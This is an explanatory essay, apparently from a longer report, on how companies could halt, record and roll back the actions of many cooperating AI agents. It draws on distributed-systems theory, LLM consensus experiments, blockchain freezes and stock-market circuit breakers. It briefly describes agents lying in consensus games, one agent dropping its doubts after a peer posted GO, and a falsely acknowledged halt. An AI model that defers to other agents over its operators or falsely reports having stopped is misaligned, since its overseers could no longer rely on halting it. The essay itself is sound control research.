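If one honest operator might fall for a false alarm and one might miss a real one, only a threshold of 4 works. If two might fall for a false alarm, no threshold works. Before anything has gone wrong, it is hard to estimate how many operators might make each mistake, but more possible mistakes leave fewer workable thresholds. If the staff of all five honest companies ask the same model whether to halt, one error by the model could lead all five to sign. He and Yu warn that adding more approvers helps only if it measurably reduces such shared errors.

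### What a network split does

Suppose a cable fault divides the marketplace so that A, B, C and D can reach one another but not E, F and G. The larger group signs a halt but cannot send it to the smaller one.

E, F and G know only that they have lost contact, which would also happen if the cable had failed and nobody had ordered a halt. Since they cannot tell the two situations apart, they must behave the same way in both. If their rule is to keep working, they will miss the halt, but if it is to stop, every cable fault will shut down three healthy companies. No protocol can guarantee both that a halt reaches everyone and that operators keep working when there is no halt. Signatures and higher thresholds do not change this, because they cannot get a message through to operators who have lost contact.

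Bracha and Toueg use a similar argument to show that no consensus procedure can tolerate the failure of half its participants. If each half could decide without the other, the two halves could decide differently when messages between them were delayed long enough.

Operators can still choose, for each kind of work, whether to risk stopping unnecessarily or continuing after a halt has been called. Payments might stop after a minute without contact, while trucks already on the road complete their deliveries. Using a lease also favors stopping. An attacker who can cut the connection can exploit any such rule, either to keep a halt from arriving or to cause one. Restarting is simpler because, with a threshold of 5, neither side of a four-to-three split can restart the marketplace, so anything that has stopped stays stopped until the connection returns.

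### Spreading a halt to 10,000 agents

Seven operators can message one another directly, but in a network with thousands of small operators, nobody may have a complete list of them. In a gossip protocol, each participant that has a message passes it to a few others chosen at random, and they do the same in the next round.

If every informed participant tells *b* others per round, the number of rounds needed to reach all *N* is roughly

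*R* ≈ log₁₊ᵦ *N* + (ln *N*) / *b*

with the base of the first logarithm equal to 1 + *b*. The first term covers the early growth, when almost every message finds someone new. The second covers the stragglers, when most messages go to participants that already know.

Suppose halt software attached to each of 10,000 agents forwards the halt message to three others per round. The formula gives 6.6 + 3.1, or about 10 rounds. On average, about 250 agents have the message after four rounds, 3,200 after six and 9,700 after eight. After ten, the average number without it is below one. If a round takes one second, the halt takes about ten seconds. It uses about 95,000 messages, compared with 10,000 if A had a full list and contacted each agent itself.

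The extra messages make gossip resilient to faulty agents. If a fifth of the agents receive the halt but never pass it on, the spread takes only about two more rounds. Gossip is very likely, but not guaranteed, to reach every agent, and the estimate assumes that each agent can pick from the whole network at random. A sub-agent that is on nobody's contact list will not receive the halt. The messages also need signatures, because a false halt would spread as quickly as a real one.

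### Recording what was in progress

To decide what to undo after a freeze, the operators need a record of the state of every system. Suppose A's system sends the bank, D, an instruction to pay $500, and each company saves a copy of its own records. If A saves before sending and D saves after receiving, the copies show a payment but no instruction to make it. If A saves after sending and D saves before receiving, no copy shows the payment.

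Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, solved this without a shared clock. They compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds from several positions and combining the pictures. Their method uses a special message called a marker:

1. A saves its own state, then sends a marker on each of its connections before sending anything else there.
2. An operator that receives its first marker saves its own state immediately, treats that connection as empty and sends markers on all its own connections.
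3. On every other connection, it records the messages that arrive after it saved its state and before the marker on that connection. These were in transit.
4. Once a marker has arrived on every connection, the operator shares what it has recorded with the others.

Messages on a connection arrive in the order they were sent, so any message that arrives before the marker was sent before the sender saved its state. In the example, the $500 instruction appears either in D's records or as a message in transit. This fixes the problem with asking B and C separately whether their outboxes and inboxes are empty.

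The original method records state while work continues, but a halt message can serve as the marker. Each operator would stop its agents when it saves its state. The combined record would contain every company's frozen state and the messages in transit, which the operators would have to accept, reject or reverse. Honest operators with reliable connections get a consistent stopping point without agreeing on one beforehand.

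A faulty operator can spoil this by leaving a payment out of its records or never sending its markers. If the companies also sign their ordinary messages, the other party to the payment can produce its copy and expose the omission. Two faulty operators can still hide the payments and messages they exchanged.

### Finding out when delegated work has ended

A snapshot covers only the operators that take part in it, and A may not know all the agents working on its order. In 1980 Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method for detecting when work that spreads from one participant to others has ended. Applied to agents, it has three rules. An idle agent that receives work remembers who sent it. A busy agent acknowledges any further work message at once. An agent acknowledges the message that made it busy only when it has finished its work and received acknowledgments for everything it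 delegated.

In the yoghurt order, B's agent passes work to its two sub-agents and to C's freight agent, which hires a carrier's agent. When the carrier's agent has finished, it acknowledges C's request, and C's agent can then acknowledge B's request. Once B's two sub-agents have also reported, B's agent acknowledges A's request. A then knows that all the work has ended, even though it doesn't know about the carrier's agent.

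In a halt, the agents would pass the stop order down the same chain, and an agent that had stopped would count as finished. If C's agent crashes, its acknowledgment never arrives, and A correctly treats the halt as undetermined. A false acknowledgment is more dangerous, because if C's agent acknowledges while the carrier's agent is still working, A will wrongly conclude that everything has stopped. The method also tracks only agents and their messages, so a truck can still be on the road, or a charge still going through at the bank, after the last acknowledgment arrives.

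### Language models as participants

Operators might want to let their agents arrange the halt among themselves, since the agents already exchange messages. Researchers have tested how well language models reach agreement in much simpler conditions.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other agents' proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another.

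Of 600 runs with no faulty agents, 41.6 percent succeeded. The success rate was 67.4 percent with Qwen3-14B and 15.8 percent with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6 percent of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3 percent. Merely warning that faulty agents might be present cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

The researchers then added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest ones, and the success rate collapsed with just one. This happened even though the faulty agents could not tell different lies to different recipients, as A did in the broadcast example. The groups mostly failed by running out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. In a halt, running out of time would mean that the agents kept trading while they debated whether to stop.

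Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. According to the classical rule, fifteen honest participants can cope with up to seven liars. In one set of ten runs per condition, the agents agreed 70 percent of the time with no liars, 10 percent with two and 30 percent with four. When the researchers added ordinary code that removed the highest and lowest proposals, one of each per liar, before the agents saw them, agreement rose to 100 percent with two liars and with four.

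The filter also worked when the researchers set it to handle six liars and there were none, raising agreement from 60 to 100 percent. But in the tests with liars, the liars pushed toward the two ends of the range, which are the values the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar who proposed more plausible numbers could get past it.

Results from small models understate how well agents can reach agreement. In *AgentsNet* (2025), a set of coordination tasks without faulty agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 1.00 out of 1 on reaching consensus, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.69 and Llama 4 Scout 0.67. Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one would probably do well in the number game. The case for keeping models out of the halt protocol should therefore not rest on these failure rates.

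Bracha's proof depends on honest operators echoing only one version. Ordinary software can enforce that with a single stored value, but language models are prone to reconsider. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents often revise their answers after reading their peers' reasoning, so an apparent agreement may not last. Revising answers is useful when solving a problem but harmful when counting votes. Agents can also be persuaded. In July, an OpenAI agent set aside its doubts when another agent posted GO. If a provider withdraws a model, as Anthropic had to in June, agents that run on it cannot pass on a halt or take part in a restart.

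A model can watch for duplicate orders and recommend a halt, and an operator can decide whether to sign. After that, ordinary software should check the signatures, compare the messages and count to five, since these steps need no judgment. The software should be on machines that keep running when the agents stop.

Such software can contain mistakes, and AI can help find them. Burgelin and colleagues built a system in which AI agents design consensus protocols and prove them correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It produced a new protocol in about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, that was faster on average than the best existing ones when the workload included writes. It also found four previously unknown safety flaws in published protocols. When the researchers gave a general-purpose coding agent a similar task without these aids, many of its versions stopped serving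 users while most machines still worked. A proof covers every order of message arrival that the model of the protocol allows, which is more than tests can try.

The system's proofs so far cover safety (the machines never contradict one another) but not liveness (a request eventually takes effect). A halt protocol needs both, since one that never delivered a halt message would satisfy every safety condition. Decentralized Thoughts proves both for Bracha's broadcast in a few paragraphs. That simplicity is a good reason to use Bracha's broadcast, or the even simpler forwarding of signed messages, for the halt and to use consensus only for the restart.

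## Freezing or reversing a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what, copied in full on many computers. On most current blockchains, independent organizations called validators run the computers that add new entries. One validator groups users' transactions into a block, and the others check it against shared rules. The block joins the ledger only if enough of them accept it. On many chains, the validators who accept it must hold more than two-thirds of the stake, which is the coins that validators and their backers have put up as security. No validator can switch off another, but if those with a third of the stake stop accepting blocks, no block can reach the required share and nobody can add to the ledger.

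Validators have used this power several times to stop thefts. Unlike companies A, B and C, they start with a known list of members, a threshold written into the software and one record that all of them accept. Even with these advantages, they took hours to stop the chain and days to decide what to undo.

### BNB Smart Chain, October 2022

BNB Smart Chain is closely linked to the crypto exchange Binance. A bridge connects it to a sister chain, taking in coins on one blockchain and paying out their equivalent on the other. On October 6, 2022, an attacker forged a proof that the bridge accepted. Nansen's *BNB Chain’s Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained* reconstructs the theft from the transaction record. The bridge paid the attacker one million BNB, the chain's own coin, at 18:26 UTC and another million at 20:43, after 15 failed attempts. The coins were worth about $566 million.

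Selling that many coins would have been slow and conspicuous, so four minutes after the first theft, the attacker began pledging them as collateral at a lending service and borrowed about $147 million in coins tied to the dollar. The attacker then moved about $137 million to other blockchains.

BNB Chain (2022) wrote the next day that "decentralized chains are not designed to be stopped." Its team had contacted the validators one by one, which delayed the halt because the 44 validators, 26 of them active, were in different time zones. Rekt's *BNB Bridge* puts the halt about 90 minutes after the second theft, or 3 hours and 47 minutes after the first, while Nansen says BNB Chain announced it three hours after the hack. The halt cut the attacker off from about $430 million still on the chain.

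Each validator could stop without waiting for the others, but restarting required them all to adopt the same rules. At 04:00 on October 7 the developers released *v1.1.15* of BNB Chain's software, which rejected transactions from the attacker's addresses, suspended the bridge and set the block number at which the new rules took effect. Every validator had to replace the old program and restart. The chain resumed at about 06:40 as validators adopted the update, according to CoinDesk's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022). BNB Chain promised a vote on whether to freeze the stolen funds, although the update had already blocked the accounts that held them.

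Rekt questioned whether a chain with 26 active validators had ever been decentralized, and Blockworks' *Binance’s Crypto Dips on Heels of Confirmed Exploit on BNB Chain* raised the same doubt. BNB Chain replied that the calls had kept the loss down. The small number of validators that the critics objected to was also why the calls worked, since nobody could have telephoned thousands of validators in an evening. Later that month BNB Chain (2022) proposed controls that would rely less on phone calls: a delay on very large transfers, an automatic pause when the software detects a forged proof, and a right for any single validator to pause the bridge in an emergency. That right would let one faulty validator close the bridge, but the rest of the chain would keep running.

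### Sui, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain, by exploiting a mathematical error in its code. Cetus disabled its main trading pools within 30 minutes, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*, which is based on the company's own report, but the attacker had already taken the money. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum, a separate blockchain, and about $162 million stayed on Sui in accounts that only the attacker could use.

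Cetus sought help from the Sui Foundation, the validators and other companies on the network. The validators kept the chain running but changed a configuration file so that their computers would reject transactions from the attacker's addresses, which required neither a vote nor a software upgrade, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*. Once validators with more than 33 percent of the stake were rejecting them, the attacker's transactions could no longer get the approvals they needed. The Block reports that the rejections began within 80 minutes of the attack, but Cetus's timeline gives the time as 12:50 UTC, which would make the delay about an hour longer.

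By the same arithmetic, validators holding a third of the stake could freeze anyone's account. Critics quoted by Blockworks feared that validators would use the power again for weaker reasons, or that regulators would compel them to. The Sui Foundation replied that it could not block addresses or tell validators what to do. Blockworks was skeptical because a validator needed 30 million SUI in stake, which made a strong suggestion from the Foundation hard to ignore. The freeze also had no end date.

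Mysten Labs, the company that develops Sui, proposed software that would let a pre-chosen recovery transaction skip the signature check, but withdrew it within hours after a backlash. A week later, validators voted to approve a similar mechanism with limits. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes the voting rules. Validators' votes counted in proportion to their stake, and the Foundation's own stake did not count. To pass, the proposal needed more than half of the stake to vote yes or no, and more stake voting yes than no. Coin holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes.

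The upgrade allowed only two transactions, one for each of the attacker's accounts. They moved the money to a shared wallet that needed four of six keys. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec each held two keys. Cetus planned to cover the rest of its users' losses from its own treasury and a loan from the Foundation. Cetus reopened on June 8.

Freezing the money required a third of the stake and took a few hours, while taking it back required a majority and took several days. It seems right that taking money back should be harder, because validators can lift a mistaken freeze but cannot easily recover money they have given to the wrong person.

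### Flow, December 2025

An attacker disguised coins on the Flow blockchain as ordinary data, which its software lets anyone copy, and produced nearly 88 billion counterfeit FLOW, the network's coin, along with copies of a dozen other coins. The times given here come from the technical post-mortem by Flow (2026) and are converted to UTC, all on December 27.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:25 | The attacker installs the first malicious programs |
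| 07:35 | Copying begins |
| 07:42 | Counterfeit coins reach outside exchanges |
| 08:06 | The first assets leave over bridges |
| 09:30 | Staff receive the first warning signal |
| 11:56 | Further transfers confirm an attack |
| 13:21 | The attacker makes the last transfer |
| 13:23 | Validators halt the network |

The alarm for total coin supply did not go off because the attacker had copied existing coins without using the function that creates new ones. Staff first had to check that a large investor wasn't selling. Validators around the world then had to coordinate the halt, which came almost four hours after the first warning. By then, the attacker had moved about $3.9 million off the network. Outside exchanges had received 1.09 billion counterfeit FLOW. OKX, Gate.io and MEXC froze the coins they received and later returned 484 million for destruction.

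Flow then announced that it would return the ledger to its state before the attack and that users would have to redo any transactions they had made since. Alex Smirnov, co-founder of the bridge company deBridge, objected that nobody had consulted his team, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Flow Blockchain Faces Backlash Over Rollback Plan After $3.9M Hack* (2025). A large exchange that traded FLOW hadn't known about the plan either. DeBridge and LayerZero, another company that links blockchains, wanted Flow to fix the flaw and block the attacker's addresses instead, as BNB Chain had done.

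Flow extended its consultation and dropped the plan. The post-mortem describes restoring the old ledger as one option under review, but Crowdfund Insider reported that the validators had already decided to do it. Flow has since promised to distinguish proposals from final decisions.

The replacement plan kept every legitimate transaction. On December 29, about 48 hours after the halt, validators restarted the main part of the network with 1,060 accounts frozen. They then approved software that let a governance council seize and destroy counterfeit coins. The second part of the network, which runs programs written for Ethereum, reopened on January 2. Flow (2026) announced that by January 30 the council had destroyed 87.4 billion counterfeit FLOW, and Kraken, Gate.io and Coinbase were again accepting deposits and withdrawals.

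This plan also hurt innocent people, because the attacker owned only a small share of the frozen accounts. Most belonged to users who had traded on exchanges where counterfeit and real coins had mixed. Flow unfroze many of these accounts within a day of the restart, after checking that they held no counterfeit coins.

### What a late halt can save

| | BNB Smart Chain | Sui | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
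| Start of attack to stop | About 3 hours 47 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes or longer | 5 hours 58 minutes |
| What stopped | The whole chain | The attacker's accounts | The whole chain |
| Loss that escaped | About $137 million | About $60 million | About $3.9 million |
| Stop to first restart | About 8.5 hours | The chain kept running | About 48 hours |

When the validators of BNB Smart Chain and Sui acted, they could still freeze roughly three-quarters of the stolen value, because the attackers had taken more than they could quickly exchange for other assets. Faulty agents may not leave time to intervene, since a wrong order or a leaked document can do harm as soon as it is sent.

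Validators also have a simpler task than agents' operators, because every transfer on a chain has to pass through them and they can halt the chain by stopping. A's agent can act through a bank, a warehouse and a freight broker, and no single group has to approve all of those actions. The closest equivalent to a chain's validators would be a marketplace that handles all orders and payments.

### A reversal that split the ledger

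In June 2016 an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million to $60 million, from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. At the time, computers called miners did the work that validators do now.

Developers first proposed a freeze, which the Ethereum Foundation (2016) described as temporary and within the existing rules. Under the proposal, miners had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the frozen money, and if it did, they discarded it without charging a fee. Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that anyone could therefore send miners heavy computations for free and crowd out legitimate transactions. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the problem affects any attempt to exclude transactions based on what they do when they run. BNB Smart Chain and Sui blocked senders' addresses, which a computer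 can check before running anything. A halt on agents would also have to block requests by either sender or content. Refusing a listed credential takes little computation, but a gateway that needs a model to read every request before refusing it would be easy to overload.

The community then chose a reversal. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that on July 20 the software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could withdraw their share, and that roughly 85 percent of miners adopted the change. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) documents a one-time transfer of balances that left earlier transactions in place, although people often describe it as rewinding the blockchain.

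Supporters of the fork wanted to return stolen money. Opponents held that "code is law" and saw conflicts of interest among the supporters, as Fortune (2016) reported. Some opponents kept running the unchanged ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who held ether at the time of the split owned the same amount on both chains. A signed payment on one chain was also valid on the other, so a recipient could copy it to the second chain and collect twice. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* how users could separate their holdings. The Ethereum Classic project blamed the fork's developers for leaving out a protection that would have prevented these losses.

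Companies that trade through agents could split in the same way. If B accepts that an order is void and C does not, each can hold records valid by its own rules, and a signed payment instruction might be accepted under both sets of rules. A reversal therefore needs an identifier that every later instruction must include, so that a bank can tell which version of events the instruction belongs to.

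### Councils with emergency powers

Votes are slow, so some networks give a small council the power to act. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* describes one use of this power. About $292 million was stolen from the Kelp DAO project on April 18, 2026, and 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, then ended up on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Three days after the theft, Arbitrum's Security Council, which needs nine of its twelve keys to act, changed the network's software so that it could move the coins without the holder's key. The council sent them to an address that only a further governance decision can unlock and undid the software change in the same transaction, without interrupting anyone else's activity.

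The council had acted within its powers, although many users may not have known it had them. Travers Smith warns that a council could mistakenly seize an innocent person's assets, leaving that person with a claim against whoever received them and perhaps against the council.

Attackers can also target emergency powers. Earlier that April, attackers posing as a trading firm spent more than $1 million of their own money winning the trust of people at Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. They obtained advance approvals from members of its Security Council and used them to drain about $285 million in twelve minutes. A council that can halt or reverse agents' actions needs safeguards in case its members are deceived, such as a delay before an approval takes effect. But a halt has to be fast, so the delay makes more sense for restarts and reversals.

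### Why an old ledger does not bring back the old world

Smirnov's objection to Flow's first plan follows from how a bridge works. Suppose a user sent $1,000 from Flow to Ethereum during the six hours before the halt. The bridge took $1,000 on Flow and paid out $1,000 on Ethereum. Restoring Flow's old ledger would give the user back the $1,000 on Flow without reversing the payment on Ethereum. The user would then have $2,000, and whoever funded the bridge would be $1,000 short. A user who had moved money from Ethereum to Flow would have paid on Ethereum and have nothing on Flow.

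The attacker would keep the $3.9 million, since it had already left the network. Smirnov stressed that deBridge's own money was not at risk, because its design holds no pool of users' funds, and that others would bear the cost. His case is persuasive for the period in question, but if Flow had stopped within a minute, before anything crossed a bridge, restoring the old ledger might have been the cleanest solution.

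A, B and C would not have even that option, because they keep no shared record that they could restore.

### The domino effect

When participants keep separate records, one participant's rollback can force others to roll back too. The computer scientist Brian Randell described this in 1975 as the domino effect. Suppose A, B and C each save a copy of their systems from time to time, but at different moments:

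1. A's agent sends B a mistaken order at 9:05. A restores its copy from 9:00, in which it has not sent the order.
2. B's records now contain an order that A never sent. B restores its latest earlier copy, from 8:55.
3. B had booked a truck with C at 8:57, so C now has a booking that B never made. C restores its copy from 8:50.
4. C had sent A a price quote at 8:52. A's copy from 9:00 contains that quote, but C no longer has any record of sending it. A has to go back again, to its copy from 8:40.

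A mistake made at 9:05 has erased 25 minutes of A's work. If B's or C's restored copy contains a message that A sent after 8:40, A no longer has a record of sending it, so the copy containing the message must be rolled back further. With unlucky timing, the rollbacks end only when everyone is back at the beginning. Messages that the receiver has lost are less of a problem, because the sender can keep them and send them again.

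A joint snapshot of the kind Chandy and Lamport devised prevents the chain reaction, because every participant's copy is consistent with the others'. But the snapshot must predate the fault, and all three companies must return to it. B would be unlikely to agree to lose its other customers' orders to undo A's mistake. The companies that had dealt with Flow were in much the same position.

### Compensation instead of restoration

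Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed another approach in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. They were concerned with database jobs that ran for hours and blocked other work. A saga divides such a job into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each step that the system may later have to cancel comes with a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. The system aims for one of two results:

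*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or, if the job fails after step *j*,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensations run in reverse order, and each cancels the effect of its step without restoring the exact earlier state. Suppose B has 1,000 crates in stock. A reserves 400, which leaves 600, and another customer reserves 100, which leaves 500. Restoring the old state would set the stock to 1,000 and wipe out the other customer's reservation. Compensation adds 400 to the current 500, giving the correct figure of 900.

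The drawback is that everyone can see the intermediate states and act on them. A third customer who wanted 600 crates may have gone elsewhere because only 500 were available, and compensation can't recover that sale. A compensating transaction can also hit an error, and one of Garcia-Molina and Salem's answers was for a person to step in.

By this standard, Flow's second plan was mostly compensation. The council destroyed counterfeit coins with new transactions. It also refilled trading pools that had paid out real assets for fakes, using money recovered from the attacker and money from the treasury of Flow's foundation. The recovery on Sui and the DAO transfer also added new entries without deleting old ones.

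### Sorting the steps of one order

Suppose A's agent again orders 400 crates in place of 40, at $5 each, but nobody notices until noon. By then three companies have taken six steps:

| Time | Step | Type | What is left after undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A's agent enters 400 crates in A's own stock plan, which no other system reads | Reversible | Nothing |
| 9:02 | A's agent tells B's agent about a sale that A has not announced | Irreversible | B still knows |
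| 9:05 | B charges A a 20 percent deposit, $400 | Compensable | Two entries in the accounts, and perhaps a bank fee |
| 9:10 | B reserves 400 crates | Compensable | Sales that B turned down in the meantime |
| 9:15 | A's agent sends C's agent the door code to A's cold store | Irreversible, but A can change the code | The cost of a new code |
| 11:00 | C's truck leaves with the crates | Compensable | Fuel, the driver's time and some of the yoghurt's shelf life |

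The two disclosures show that an irreversible step need not cause irreversible harm. C cannot forget the door code, but A can make the code useless by changing it. A has no similar remedy for the leak about the sale. It could bring the sale forward or cancel it, but either would be a new business decision and would not undo the leak.

The types also change with time. Before 11:00, canceling the truck would have cost a fee at most. Once A's shops have sold the yoghurt, nobody can return it. A freeze at noon gives the companies time to decide, but the truck's load keeps aging during that time.

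They also have to compensate in the right order. If B puts the 400 crates back into its available stock while they are still on the road, its agent may sell them to someone else. B can release the crates and refund the deposit only after the truck returns. If C doesn't answer, B cannot safely do its part. If B refuses to refund the $400, A has to rely on its contract.

Undoing the whole order would be wasteful because A does need 40 crates. The truck could deliver those and bring the other 360 back, and B could keep $40 as the deposit on the smaller order and refund $360. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed for forward recovery, which completes the remaining steps instead of canceling the earlier ones. People settling a dispute readily make such a change, but agents can do so only if their operators have agreed that a halted order may continue in a changed form.

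### Rollback for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* by Alan Chan and colleagues (2025) proposes several shared systems outside the agents themselves. One is rollbacks, which would void or undo an agent's actions, much as a bank can reverse a fraudulent card payment. The paper sets out an agenda and does not test a working system.

Researchers have since built and tested rollback for cases where one party controls everything the agent changes. Boyang Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that saves the state of a computer's files before an agent's commands take effect. In tests, the system restored the files after every failure and added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5 percent, to each transaction. This is restoration in the strict sense, and it works because nobody else has seen or used the changes.

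STRATUS, which Yinfang Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, uses agents to repair faults in cloud computing systems. If a repair leaves the system worse than before, STRATUS undoes it and tries something else. On two sets of test problems, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. Its safety guarantee assumes that only one agent at a time can change the system and that every undo command works correctly. Three companies' agents working on one order would break the first assumption, and the second would depend on each company's goodwill.

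SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng (2025), applies sagas to groups of agents that plan together. It records which steps depend on which, attaches a compensation to each step and has separate agents check the results. In planning exercises, language models working alone often broke constraints or failed to recover from disruptions, and SagaLLM did better. But planning exercises do not involve real companies affected by a cancellation, such as a dairy that has already turned other customers away or a freight company that charges a cancellation fee.

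Rollback across companies depends on the counterparty, and this difficulty is untested. The other side must be able and willing to undo its step, and must report truthfully that it has done so. It must also trust the request, because a buyer whose agent made a bad bargain has an obvious reason to call it a malfunction. Card companies already deal with customers who dispute payments they really made. If sellers have to accept every claim of malfunction, they will charge more or refuse to deal with agents, but if they can reject any claim, rollback is voluntary. Stock exchanges, which sometimes cancel trades after obvious errors, have written rules for doing so.

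Operators will have less to undo if they delay irreversible steps. BNB Chain's proposed hold on very large transfers would do this, as would the waiting period Reid and colleagues suggest for marketplaces. A bank can also reserve a deposit on a card and collect it only when the goods leave. During the delay, canceling is easy and doesn't require deciding who is to blame. Because delays also slow every honest order, long ones make sense only for large or unusual orders.

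The order of steps also matters. Each operator could publish, for every action its agent offers, whether it can reverse the action, until when and at what price. A's agent could then do the reversible steps first and leave the irreversible ones until everything else had succeeded. In the example, A's agent mentioned the unannounced sale two minutes into the order, before B had charged the deposit. If A's rules had held that message back until a person had confirmed the quantity, the sale would still be secret and the mistake would have wasted only a truck journey and some yoghurt.

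## Trading halts in stock markets

BNB Chain's team had to contact validators one by one to stop an attack. US stock exchanges compete for the same trades, but their rules already set how far share prices must fall before they all halt trading, so they don't have to negotiate a halt. They adopted the first version of these rules in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 percent in one day. The halts reliably stop trading, but it is less certain that they calm the market, and traders may sell sooner if they expect a halt.

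### How the whole US market stops

Trading halts when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, falls far enough below its previous day's close. Times are Eastern.

| Level | Fall in the index | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 percent | A 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13 percent | A 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20 percent | Trading ends for the day |

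Levels 1 and 2 can each halt the market only once a day. No official decides when to call a halt. The exchanges and several trading firms describe the process in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

1. Before trading opens, the operator of a shared data feed calculates the three index values that would trigger a halt that day.
2. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new value of the index every second.
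3. If the index has fallen 7 percent, the feed's software sends out a message that the market has reached Level 1.
4. Every stock has a primary exchange, where the company has listed it. That exchange sends a halt message for each of its stocks, and the other exchanges stop trading them too.
5. After 15 minutes the primary exchange sends a message to resume and reopens each stock, usually with an auction.

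In March 2020 this process stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 series of options. Under the same process, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, halts trades made outside the exchanges and rejects any report of a trade made during the halt, according to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview*.

CME, the exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, was the weakest link. It does not subscribe to the shared feed. When a halt looks likely, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens a conference call with other exchanges and regulators, and CME's staff manually halt trading when they hear the announcement. In March 2020 that took about a minute each time, during which some 4,400 contracts traded. CME let those trades stand, but the options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades made after the halts. A trader who had bought an option in that minute and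 sold a future to offset the risk could have been left with only the future.

Exchanges treat waiting orders differently during a halt. Nasdaq keeps them unless the customer cancels, while Cboe keeps or cancels them depending on the stock's primary exchange and the customer's settings. For its own listed stocks, NYSE keeps orders that can take part in the reopening auction and cancels hidden ones, according to its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). Customers can still withdraw orders during the halt, so they can reconsider decisions made before the latest news. A freeze on agents could likewise block new purchases but still accept cancellations.

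Trading restarts in stages. Index futures now reopen five minutes before stocks, to give traders a price to work from. Each stock then reopens on its primary exchange, and the other exchanges follow. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each March 2020 halt.

Rehearsals have helped exchanges prepare for trading halts. The data feeds run four tests a year, and exchanges must join at least two. While preparing a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a Level 3 halt, and that one feed would have rejected some closing prices on the day of the halt. They fixed both problems before a real Level 3 halt could expose them.

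*Stock market circuit breakers*, an investor page from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, still listed the same three triggers in June 2026. NYSE revised its wider halt rules in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Tweaks Trading Halt Rules for Smoother Market Data*. The exchange added a halt for when the shared feed fails or lags. A halt now officially starts when the primary exchange declares it, even if the notice arrives late, and NYSE can review any trades made in between. Halts on agents need a similar rule because some operators will always receive the message after others.

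### Price bands for single stocks

Since 2013, US exchanges have also limited how fast a single stock's price can move. Each stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band extends 5 percent either way for large companies and 10 percent for most others during most of the day. Exchanges cannot carry out trades outside the band. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the primary exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes.

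Brugler and Linton (2014) concluded in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* that pausing trading in a single stock may not improve trading in that stock, but does keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks when the market is falling. An unnamed source at a European exchange said in Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) that halts in individual stocks had worked well, but that stopping the whole market could add to the uncertainty.

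### May 6, 2010: five seconds and 20,000 canceled trades

The price bands grew out of the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one large seller's program sold about 35,000 index futures contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Dow fell about 9 percent, short of the 10 percent then needed to trigger a market-wide halt, and that trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

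At 2:45:28, CME's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, though one case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. The seller's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. Five seconds is too short for people to confer but long enough for other trading programs to send new orders, so very short automatic pauses might also suit agents.

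The pause also did not help individual stocks, where buyers were disappearing at about the same time. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* recounts that some shares traded for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from those before the crash, a threshold they chose only afterward.

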